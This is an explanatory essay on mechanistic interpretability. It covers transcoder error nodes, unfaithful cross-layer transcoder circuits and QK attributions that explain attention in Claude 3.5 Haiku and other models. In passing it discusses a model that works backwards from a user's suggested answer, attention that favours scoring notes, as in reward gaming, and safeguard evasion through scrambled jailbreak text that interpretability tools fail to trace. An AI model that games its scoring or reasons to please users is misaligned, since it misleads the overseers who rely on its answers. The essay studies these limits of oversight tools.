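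Averages also obscure the prompts on which the features fail almost completely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a partly scrambled request for malicious software, with erratic capitals, and the model refused. In the graph, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what activated the refusal features at the start of the reply. The CLT's training data probably contained little text like this. This failure matters for a safety tool because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

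### What the errors contain

Losing the trace at an error node would matter little if errors were random noise. Most of the evidence that they have structure comes from sparse autoencoders, which leave the same general kind of error as transcoders.

Engels et al. (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the error from the autoencoder's input. According to a summary by IAIFI, an AI and physics research institute, a linear function of the input explained roughly half of the variance in the error vector and over 90% of its norm. The predictable part probably consists largely of features that the autoencoder hasn't learned, so a larger dictionary might capture them. The rest seems to contain fewer such features but still accounts for a proportional share of the damage to predictions when researchers insert the autoencoder's output into the model.

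*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* (June 2025), a preliminary report from an AI Safety Camp project, examines errors in the circuit Gemma-2 2B uses to choose a verb that agrees with "girls" in texts like "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers scaled performance so that the full model scores 1 and a model with the whole circuit averaged out scores 0. When they replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their average values in all but the last two layers, performance fell to 0.13. When they also restored about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, with the errors still averaged out, performance recovered to roughly 0.75–0.9.

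The later features evidently depend on something in the earlier errors. The researchers favour the explanation that the model builds these features over several layers and that the errors hold the unfinished versions. The errors may instead contain ordinary features that the autoencoders missed, or older mechanisms that the model still uses as a backup.

A commenter suggested a more mundane explanation, that removing the errors may make the activations so unlike anything the model normally produces that later layers fail. One of the researchers replied that this wouldn't easily explain why inserting errors from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number moved the model towards the other verb form. The errors must therefore contain some information about the particular prompt, and the commenter agreed that this made the mundane explanation much weaker.

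The experiment covers one grammatical task, in which residual-stream errors did far more damage than MLP and attention-layer errors. Attribution graphs built on transcoders have error nodes only for MLPs, so the effect could be smaller in those graphs.

A large error can also be fairly harmless. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the result. This reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's. Some of what transcoders reconstruct apparently has little effect on what the model writes. The percentages of unexplained variance are therefore a poor guide to how much important computation is missing.

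Another way to deal with errors is to skip the learned dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced subject-verb agreement through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly on this task. Their attribution method also freezes attention, so it helps with the errors but not with explaining attention.

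Neurons also have drawbacks. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while single neurons almost never did. At the usual graph sizes, some transcoders also had higher replacement scores than the neurons.

### Right output, wrong mechanism

A transcoder can match an MLP's output using a different mechanism, just as different sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list. A graph built from that transcoder would describe the transcoder's mechanism, not the MLP's. Interpretability researchers call the degree of match between the two mechanisms mechanistic faithfulness.

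Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example. The model to be explained takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns these two features for each number, which is the right answer. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear over and over in the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises $p$ as a whole and outputs $p$:

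$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The sparsity penalty favors the new solution because it needs only one active feature for $p$, while the correct solution needs three. But the original model doesn't treat $p$ specially. It handles the first number independently of the second and third, whereas in the transcoder all three jointly produce each output. Both give the right answer on $p$, so an error node wouldn't reveal the difference.

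The difference does appear in the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. When Olah added a training penalty for mismatched Jacobians, the false feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly off. Olah presents this as tentative and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model, because superposition would blur the true Jacobian.

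Shabalin and Piotrowski later measured this kind of match for a transcoder on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. It scored only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Almost all of that came from features that closely copied a single neuron, and the other features scored about 0.05 on their own. They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, and most features in one had no close match in the other. In transcoders with a million features, only about 22,000 had one. Superposition may explain some of the low Jacobian score, but it is hard to see why features that the model really uses would depend on the transcoder's starting point.

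Cross-layer transcoders have an additional way to go wrong, which Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated in February 2026. They built a two-layer model by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true and each input is +1 or −1. The first layer computes

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad u_4 = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

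and the second combines these into the answer, $\text{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4 - 1)$. If a and b differ, one of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is 1, and the same goes for c and d. The sum reaches 2 only when both pairs differ, and then the answer is 1.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating a single feature in the second. Its eight working features in the first layer formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer straight into the second layer's output. An attribution graph made from this CLT would have no errors and a perfect replacement score, but it would show the answer coming directly from the inputs. In the model itself, however, cutting the link between the two layers destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders kept both steps of the computation.

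The training objective rewards the shortcut because an active feature can write to additional layers with little extra penalty. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined into a single vector, so four equally long vectors count only twice as much as one, rather than four times. Separate features in later layers would be penalized more.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case in their Copenhagen example. In the graph from per-layer transcoders, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other over several layers. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) didn't show this.

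The evidence from real models is less clear because nobody knows the true circuits. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had about the same number in each layer. In the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B, active features were less concentrated in the early layers. Their number peaked in layer 16, though the early layers still had more than their low errors seemed to require.

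Lange and colleagues also compared how per-layer transcoders and the CLT explain Gemma-2-2B's recall of the MIT software licence, which it has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". This also worked on a licence the researchers had made up. They found no matching features in the CLT, whose graph looked like pure memorisation. They concede that the CLT could be right about this prompt, but it still seems to miss features that affect the model's output.

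Goodfire's researchers saw something similar when GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that favour later years for any starting year, but some of the CLT's features mattered only for starting years close to 1711, and one only for 1711 itself. However, the researchers had chosen the features using only this prompt, which may have made the features look narrower than the whole mechanism.

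Readers of the February paper disagreed about how much the shortcut matters. One reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than +1 and −1. One of the researchers liked the test but replied that two mechanisms can give the same output on every input and still be different. The reader's standard is enough for predicting behaviour, but not for finding out whether a model went through a particular intermediate step, as someone checking its reasoning might want to do.

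A fix may not be easy. Lange and colleagues thought the most promising fix was to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, but a reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how the active features were spread across the layers.

### Errors in queries and keys

These problems carry over to any attempt to explain attention with features. An attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, and at each of them the stream contains errors from all the earlier layers. If we write each vector as a part that the features explain plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$, and $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the head's QK circuit, the score has four terms:

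$$s_{ij} = \hat{x}_i^\top M \hat{x}_j + \hat{x}_i^\top M \varepsilon_j + \varepsilon_i^\top M \hat{x}_j + \varepsilon_i^\top M \varepsilon_j$$

Only the term that multiplies the query's features by the key's features consists entirely of features. In the example of the head at "she", the score of 3 for "Maria" was the product of 2 from the query and 1.5 from the key. If features explain 80% of each, or 1.6 and 1.2, that term is 1.92, or 64% of the score. The other 1.08 comes from terms that include an error in the query, the key or both.

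Softmax can enlarge or shrink the shortfall, depending on the other scores. If features fully explained Tom's score of 1, the explained scores would give "Maria" a weight of 0.72 instead of 0.88. Adding 1 to one position's score multiplies the ratio of its weight to each other position's weight by about 2.7, so a modest error can change where a head attends.

A high completeness score doesn't rule this out, since the score doesn't account for queries and keys. When researchers do trace attention, the trace can end in error nodes, as it does in one multiple-choice example.

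Unfaithful features are harder to detect here. The four terms add up to the exact score however one divides the residual stream into features, so a correct total doesn't show that the head responded to those features. If a CLT has replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table, an explanation of attention may attribute the head's attention to an entry in that table when it actually depended on the missing step.

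## What it would mean for a goal to act through attention

In the cosine example, Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to a suggested answer and worked backwards from it. It may have done so because hints are often useful, because it tends to agree with users, or for some other reason. These explanations have very different implications for safety. To investigate them, we first need to know what would count as a goal influencing attention.

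### Goal-relevant selection

A selection rule is the condition that determines which parts of its context a model gives more weight to. Goal-relevant selection, which is not an established term in interpretability research, is a stable tendency to give weight to parts of the context because they matter to some outcome. The tendency must survive changes in wording, topic and order, and a passage must lose weight if it stops mattering to the outcome. Suppose a model gives a lot of weight to a note on how its answer will be scored. If its selection is goal-relevant, it should give the note less weight when the note turns out to describe how someone else's assignment will be scored.

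Most selection by attention doesn't depend on a goal. When a head at "she" attends to "Maria", it finds the noun that the pronoun refers to. Every useful head serves an outcome in the sense that it exists because training rewarded the model for predicting words well. But on a particular prompt, this head responds to a woman's name whether or not the name affects any outcome.

Some cases are harder to classify. Training might produce a head that attends to words like "score" and "grade" because passages with those words usually affected the model's reward. If the head attends to them even when they are irrelevant to the current answer, it favors a kind of text that is only correlated with the outcome.

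Goal-relevant selection also differs from a represented goal, which is an active feature that stands for an aim. Lindsey and colleagues found features for reward-model biases, which are a plausible example. A represented goal can cause goal-relevant selection by changing a head's queries, but either can occur without the other. A feature for "get a high score" might affect only the MLPs, while a head might attend more to scoring notes without any such feature being active.

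A goal can also be a disposition of the whole system. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) gives the example of animals that pursue reproductive success through many separate behaviours without representing that aim anywhere.

### Three rules with the same graph

A constructed example shows why an attribution graph can't tell us which kind of selection took place. A prompt contains a user's request, then a note on how the answer will be scored, and ends with "Graded answer:". At the last token, a head divides its attention between the request and the note. The note has an attention score of 2 and the request has a score of 0, so the note's weight is

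$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} = 0.88$$

and the request gets the remaining 0.12.

Now imagine three models that are identical except for this head's query and key weights. In all three, a "request" feature is active at the request, a "scoring criteria" feature at the note and a "graded answer" feature at the last token, each with a strength of 1. The head's rule is different in each model:

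- Under the recency rule, the later of the two passages gets a score of 2 and the earlier one gets 0.
- Under the query-match rule, a passage's score is 2 × "graded answer" × "scoring criteria", so both features have to be active.
- Under the standing preference, a passage's score is 2 × "scoring criteria". The 2 comes from a constant part of the query that is the same on every prompt.

Suppose this head's OV circuit connects both passages to the same later feature with a factor of 5. The edge through the head from "scoring criteria" is then 1 × 0.88 × 5 = 4.4, and the edge from "request" is 1 × 0.12 × 5 = 0.6. All three models have these attention weights and are the same outside the head, so their attribution graphs have identical edges.

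None of the graphs has an edge from "graded answer" through this head. In the query-match model, though, removing that feature would reduce the note's score to 0, which would split attention equally and change the two edges to 2.5 each. We can distinguish the rules by changing the prompt and letting the model recompute its attention. The table gives the weight on the note in each case.

| Prompt | Recency | Query match | Standing preference |
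|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Note moved before the request | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| "Graded answer:" changed to "Answer:" | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Both changes | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

With both changes, a single prompt distinguishes all three rules. The rules would be harder to tell apart in real heads, which can combine them. If recency and a standing preference each contributed 1 to the note's score, the original prompt would again give 0.88, but moving the note would give 0.50. Changing a real prompt also changes many other features, so a researcher would want to confirm the result by suppressing individual features inside the model and letting attention change in response.

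None of the prompts in the table tests whether the selection is goal-relevant, because the note applies to the answer in all of them. To test this, we could change the note to say that the criteria are for a different assignment. If the head with the standing preference still puts 0.88 of its attention on the note, it prefers text about scoring whether or not that text applies to the answer. If its attention falls to 0.50 because the "scoring criteria" feature is no longer active, the selection does depend on whether the note applies. But earlier layers would have computed that, and the head would only have responded to the result, so a researcher who studied this head alone would miss the most important part of the explanation.

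### Where a selection rule can sit

To see where a rule could be located in a model, we can write the attention score in terms of features. Leaving out errors and positional effects, the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g a_f\, a_g\, m_{fg} \;+\; \sum_g a_g\, c_g \;+\; r_i$$

Here $a_f$ is the activation of feature $f$ at the query's position, and $a_g$ is the activation of feature $g$ at the key's position. The coefficient $m_{fg}$ measures how strongly the head's query and key weights pair the two features, and $c_g$ measures how strongly the constant part of the query pairs with feature $g$. The last term, $r_i$, contains everything that doesn't depend on the features at $j$.

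The query-match rule has $m_{fg} = 2$ when $f$ is "graded answer" and $g$ is "scoring criteria", while the standing preference has $c_g = 2$ for the same $g$. The formula and softmax together suggest five places to look for a rule. This classification follows from the arithmetic and is not established.

| Place | Example | What a list of active features would show |
|---|---|---|
| Key-side feature | "Scoring criteria" is active at the note | The feature, but not that it attracts attention |
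| Query-side feature | "Graded answer" is active at the last token | The feature, but not what it makes the head attend to |
| Bias term | The constant part of the query favours "scoring criteria" | Nothing about the preference |
| Query and key weights | The weights pair "graded answer" with "scoring criteria" | Both features, but not the pairing |
| Competition in softmax | The note wins because the request has a low score | Perhaps a feature that lowers the request's score, but not its effect |

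These places overlap. The standing preference, for instance, needs both a bias term and a key-side feature, because a head can favor one passage only if it can distinguish it from the others. Recency doesn't fit this scheme, because it can act through the rotation of queries and keys by position, which no feature represents.

A key-side or query-side feature is the easiest to find, since it appears in the list with a label. But a label based on the texts that activate a feature doesn't describe what the feature does to attention. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read these effects from the weights. They multiplied the decoder vectors of sparse-autoencoder features from three Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models by the query and key weights of the next layer. The results predict whether an active feature changes what its position attends to, or how much attention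 that position attracts.

To test the predictions, they removed the predicted features on real prompts and, for comparison, features of similar size that were active at the same positions. Features that they expected to steer queries had a median effect on attention 43 to 2,161 times that of the comparison features, depending on the setting. For features that they expected to attract attention, the ratio was 9 to 37. Differences this large show that the weights contain information about attention that the labels leave out.

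Liu and Deng also found that in most layers of the Gemma models, features that promote a coherent group of words played a smaller part in attention than other features. The features that are easiest to name from the words they promote may therefore be the wrong place to start looking for selection rules. In the early layers of the Llama model, however, features that clearly recognised particular words could play a larger part than the rest.

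A query-side feature can select a passage only if it pairs with a part of the key that varies between positions. If it pairs only with the constant part, it adds the same number to every score, and softmax cancels that number. This is also why we can infer little from the size of a single score. Liu and Deng's average scores for Llama were almost all negative, but only the differences between scores affect where a head attends.

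A rule in the bias term is harder to find because no active feature corresponds to it. The constant part of a query can include the average of the model's activations, which dictionary methods often store separately from the features. Their training also discourages features that are always active. A goal equally present on every prompt could therefore end up in the constant part and never get a feature. This is speculative, and the reward-model case is some evidence against it, since the goal there had a feature even though it was active throughout the tests. However, Kamath and colleagues do report a standing preference in some of Haiku's heads, a general bias towards names.

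A rule could be even harder to notice in how the query and key weights pair two features, because both features can have harmless labels. "Graded answer" and "scoring criteria" would be unsurprising on a prompt about an exam. The safety concern is the number that makes the head respond when they occur together. That number is fixed after training, so it exists even on prompts where neither feature is active.

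Competition in softmax is different because it involves the passages that the head didn't attend to. Scores of 0 for the note and −2 for the request give the same weights as 2 and 0, but with the first pair, the explanation is that something lowered the request's score. Kamath and colleagues can compute such negative contributions, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. The number of competing passages matters too. If the note has a score of 2 and every other passage has a score of 0, the note's weight is 0.88 with one other passage, 0.42 with ten and 0.07 with a hundred. A rule that dominates attention in a short test prompt could therefore have little effect in a long document.

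The request may also have a low score because a feature that would normally raise it is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with hallucinations, where the key is to explain why "can't answer" features are inactive. They found these features by comparing prompts about a famous person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin. Comparing prompts with and without a scoring note might also reveal inactive features, provided researchers already suspect that scoring matters.

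### Features or mechanisms

Researchers disagree about whether the basic unit of an explanation should be the features in a model's activations or the mechanisms in its weights. The choice matters for attention because biases, pairings and competition are not features.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave an early statement of the features view in *Zoom In*, proposing that "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks". They called the claim speculative and compared it to early claims about biological cells, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. Some of their best evidence came from curve detectors, neurons in an image model that respond to curves at particular angles. As they rotated an image, one neuron became less active and the neuron for the next angle became more active. They also used their understanding of these neurons to set the weights of an artificial curve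 detector by hand, and it behaved much like the real ones.

Weights also matter in the features view. Olah and colleagues argue that weights connect features into circuits and become meaningful once we know which features they connect. To support this, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares weights to the instructions in a computer program and activations to its variables. We learn little from the instruction y = x + 5 unless we know what x and y stand for. Similarly, learning that a head has $m_{fg} = 2$ for some pair of features would not worry anyone until they found out that one of the features stands for scoring criteria.

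The case for mechanisms begins with the worry that dictionary methods may find the wrong features. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) distinguish "features of the activations", which describe patterns in the activations, from "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. In one of their examples, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four features will learn one for each combination, because then only one feature is active at a time instead of two. These features reconstruct the activations well but obscure the fact that the later layers read colour and shape separately.

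The same thing could happen with the scoring note. A head might respond separately to whether a passage concerns scoring and whether it applies to the current answer. If a dictionary had only a combined feature for "scoring criteria for this answer", a researcher could not tell that these responses are separate, even though that determines whether the head would attend to somebody else's scoring note.

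*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many organisations, makes the related criticism that dictionary learning describes the activations entering and leaving a mechanism, so researchers need further analysis to learn about the mechanism itself. The review also says that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature, although it allows that confused concepts can still be useful. Olah had already conceded that a good definition was surprisingly hard to find. For example, defining a feature as a property that people can name rules out any that people don't understand.

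Ameisen and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say that sparse autoencoders decompose a model's representations rather than its computations, and they use transcoders to address this. Chughtai and Bushnaq count transcoders among the methods that use more information about the model, but doubt that existing methods solve all the problems they describe. The transcoders only cover MLPs, so the criticism is strongest for attention, where selection rules operate.

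The alternative is to break up the weights directly. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that parameters carry out a model's computation and activations are the results. They split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. Only a few pieces should matter on any given input, so removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged. If the method worked perfectly, a pairing that made a head favour scoring notes could be a separate piece.

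The method doesn't yet work perfectly, because an optimiser that searches for harmful combinations can still change the output drastically by removing only pieces the method labels unimportant. Starting from weights also doesn't solve the problem with attribution graphs. Bushnaq and colleagues drew such graphs for their own pieces and caution that the graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another but not the function that connects them.

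The mechanisms view also has a weakness. A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* pointed out that someone could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still have no idea whether it was safe, because the same weights could be safe for one kind of data and dangerous for another. Replying to a different comment, one of the post's authors agreed that their case was "not a knockdown argument".

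The limits of features matter more for some purposes than for others. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that looking for features is a reasonable way to find examples of worrying behaviour. But some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and check that each one is safe. Smith objects that this assumes everything important has its own feature. A selection rule in a bias term or in the pairing of two harmless features would be a counterexample, because every feature on the list could pass the check.

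Researchers probably need both dictionary features and pieces of the weights to show that a selection rule is stable. Dictionary features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A single tendency to attend to scoring information could likewise appear as a different pair of features on each prompt, and researchers would have to recognise that all the pairs belong to one rule. A piece of the weights stays the same from prompt to prompt, so it is a more natural way to describe a lasting tendency. But researchers still have to find out what it responds to, which Bushnaq and colleagues do partly by looking at the texts on which their pieces are active.

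## Explaining an attention score by pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a way to calculate which features make a head attend where it does on a real prompt. Their QK attributions split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, with one feature at the position that attends and the other at the position it attends to. They also measured how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph, so that a researcher can see which heads' scores to examine.

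### Multiplying out the score

The method uses sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. An autoencoder describes the residual stream at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_f a_{i,f}\, d_f + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $a_{i,f}$ is the activation of feature $f$, $d_f$ is its decoder vector, $b$ is a bias that is the same at every position, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The attention score is $x_i^\top M x_j$, where $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the head's QK circuit. Substituting the sum for both vectors and multiplying out gives nine kinds of term:

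| | Key-side features | Key-side bias | Key-side error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-side features | $a_{i,f}\,a_{j,g}\;d_f^\top M d_g$ | $a_{i,f}\;d_f^\top M b$ | $a_{i,f}\;d_f^\top M \varepsilon_j$ |
| Query-side bias | $a_{j,g}\;b^\top M d_g$ | $b^\top M b$ | $b^\top M \varepsilon_j$ |
| Query-side error | $a_{j,g}\;\varepsilon_i^\top M d_g$ | $\varepsilon_i^\top M b$ | $\varepsilon_i^\top M \varepsilon_j$ |

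Summed over all the features, these terms equal the score exactly. The factor $d_f^\top M d_g$ is the pairing coefficient, called $m_{fg}$ in the discussion of selection rules, and $b^\top M d_g$ is the $c_g$ that can hold a standing preference. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and label the features, so a researcher can read down the list. If the model rescales the residual stream before computing queries and keys, they treat the rescaling as a fixed linear step and apply it to the feature vectors first.

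In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) had already split attention scores into feature pairs in a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. A few months later, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did the same for some heads in GPT-2 small. One of those heads attends to square brackets whatever the current word is, and they traced this mainly to a bias. Kamath and colleagues later explored the idea in more depth and added a systematic way to connect the pairs to the edges of a graph.

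### A large contribution can explain nothing

The largest terms in the list are not necessarily the ones that direct attention. Suppose a head at "she" in "Maria paid Tom. Then she" can attend only to "Maria", "paid" and "Tom". At "she", a "female pronoun" feature has an activation of 2 and a "storytelling" feature has an activation of 3. On the key side, a "woman's name" feature has an activation of 1 at "Maria", and "storytelling" has an activation of 2 at all three words. The pairing coefficients are 1.5 for "female pronoun" with "woman's name", 0.25 for "female pronoun" with "storytelling", 1 for "storytelling" with itself and 0 for the remaining pair. Without biases and errors, the contributions are:

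| Query-side feature × key-side feature | "Maria" | "paid" | "Tom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Female pronoun" × "woman's name" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "Female pronoun" × "storytelling" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Storytelling" × "woman's name" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Storytelling" × "storytelling" | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Attention score | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Weight in the attention pattern | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

In a list for "Maria", the top entry is the 6 from "storytelling" with itself, which makes up 60% of the score. But it doesn't explain why the head attends to "Maria", because softmax cancels any amount $c$ that all the scores share:

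$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_m e^{s_m + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_j}}{e^c \sum_m e^{s_m}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

Without this pair, the scores would be 4, 1 and 1, and the attention weights would stay the same. If the pair that contributes 3 were removed instead, all three scores would be 7 and each word would get a third of the attention.

Every term in the middle column of the nine-term table cancels in the same way, however large it is. (The cancellation is only approximate if the model rescales each position by a different factor, and it can fail if the model rotates queries and keys according to position.) Comparing a pair's contribution at the attended position with its contribution at the other positions is therefore safer. In the example, the difference is 3 for the first pair and 0 for the rest.

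### Finding the heads behind an edge

A large model can have thousands of heads, and most are irrelevant to a given edge. Kamath and colleagues find the relevant ones by computing head loadings, which measure how much each head contributes to the edge. In graphs built on transcoders, an edge can run through too many chains of heads for this to be practical. The researchers avoid such chains by "checkpointing", or putting features at every layer so that edges connect only neighbouring layers.

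Suppose a source feature $s$ is active at position $j$ in one layer and a target feature $t$ is active at position $i$ in the next. Head $h$ adds $A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h x_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$. The source feature supplies the part $a_s d_s$ of $x_j$, and the target feature accounts for the part $a_t d_t$ of the next layer's residual stream. The head loading is the dot product of what the head makes of the first with the second:

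$$L_h = a_s\, a_t \left(d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\right) A^h_{ij}$$

The sum of $L_h$ over all heads is the part of the edge that runs through attention. The rest runs through the MLP or, if both features are at the same position, directly through the residual stream.

Suppose three heads connect a "Sally" feature with an activation of 5 to a "say Sally" feature with an activation of 2.

| Head | OV factor | Attention weight | Head loading | Share |
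|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 80% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 9% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11% |

Heads A and B have the same OV factor, but A attends to "Sally" nine times as much. A researcher would therefore look up head A's score for these two positions, list the feature pairs that contribute to it and trace what activated those features. The edge is still calculated with the attention weight as a constant, and the explanation of the weight is a separate list attached to the edge.

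Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of putting features at every layer. The first replaced each attention layer with a multi-token transcoder, a trained substitute whose features move between positions through mixtures of the model's heads. The second kept the MLP transcoders and added sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer. *Progress on Attention*, an earlier progress report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, had found this design moderately useful, although the new features were often easy to guess from the old graphs. In both designs, errors accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

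The team therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the whole residual stream at each layer. Each autoencoder starts afresh from the model's real activations, which keeps the errors smaller, but influence through the MLPs is no longer linear. Transcoders had made it linear by replacing the MLPs. This design keeps the original MLPs and uses gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change on one prompt.

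This can mislead. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 - 3)$, and two features supply $u_1 = 2$ and $u_2 = 2$, so the output is 1. Multiplying each input by its gradient credits each feature with 2, but removing either one would lower the output by only 1. On a prompt where $u_2$ is 0, the neuron is inactive and the first feature gets no credit. Kamath and colleagues warn that attributions through MLPs may be hard to interpret or very specific to the prompt. Their graphs explain more about attention than the original graphs do, but are less dependable about MLPs.

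### "Aunt Sally" again

The original graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt couldn't show why Claude 3.5 Haiku copied "Sally" after the second "Aunt". Using head loadings, Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the answer. Two kinds of match raised those heads' attention scores, one for names in general and one for the names of aunts and uncles.

The model also has to represent at "Sally" that this is an aunt's name. Many edges run from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", and most of them connect an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "the last token was Aunt". The same few heads carry nearly all the strong edges. These heads' attention scores come mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" paired with features at "Aunt" for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

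This is recognisably the induction circuit from small models, but it responds to meaning as well as to repeated words. Ge and colleagues found a more literal version in GPT-2 small. In a sentence that mentions "WebM" twice, an induction head at the second "Web" attends to the first "M", and the largest contributions to its attention score come from pairing a "Web" feature with a feature for "the previous token was Web". The head that supplies the latter feature attends to the previous token largely because of positional information. Position probably matters in Haiku too, since a name should attend to the nearest title if there are several, but Kamath and colleagues left this for later work.

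A head can match even more loosely. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a Haiku head that attends from "gleam" in a line of verse to the line break after "dream". The main pair of features is a query-side feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would, so only its QK circuit is unusual.

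To test their explanation of "Sally", Kamath and colleagues turned down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. These heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it, because their OV circuits were unaffected. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead, which is strong evidence that these features direct attention on this prompt.

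The researchers suspect that they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate. If one head stops attending to "Sally", another may start. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many to produce the same effect. Explaining why one head attended to "Sally" is therefore not enough to predict what the model would do without that head.

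### Several reasons at once

Kamath and colleagues also tried a version of the prompt with an aunt called "Mary Sue". The prompt stops after the second "Aunt Mary", and Haiku completes the name with "Sue". Query-side "Mary" features pair with key-side features for the token after "Mary". Independently, "name of aunt or uncle" features on the two sides pair with each other. Cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little to the attention score.

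The weak cross terms show that the head makes at least two separate comparisons. If it made only one, each contribution would be a number for the query-side feature times a number for the key-side feature, $r_f c_g$, and the four contributions would have to satisfy

$$(r_1 c_1)(r_2 c_2) = (r_1 c_2)(r_2 c_1)$$

If both matching pairs contributed 2, for example, the two cross terms in a rank-1 table would have to multiply to 4. They are much too small for that, so the table of contributions must have a rank of at least 2.

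When a head attends to a word for several reasons, each reason is harder to test. Suppose each match adds 2 to the score of "Sue", and ten other words have scores of 0. "Sue" then gets a weight of 0.85 with both matches, 0.42 with one and 0.09 with neither. Someone who removed one match and saw the head still attending to "Sue" might wrongly conclude that the match was unimportant. Kamath and colleagues call even the two-match account "a dramatic oversimplification", because other pairs also contribute, including the general bias towards names.

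### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain individual scores, but where a head attends depends on all the scores together. Suppose that in the "Maria" example the pair that contributed 3 is missing, and another pair subtracts 3 from the scores for both "paid" and "Tom". The scores are now 7, 4 and 4, and "Maria" still gets a weight of 0.91. The list for "Maria" would contain only terms that softmax cancels, and the pair that makes the head attend to "Maria" would appear only in the lists for the other two words. Kamath and colleagues still have to search those lists by hand.

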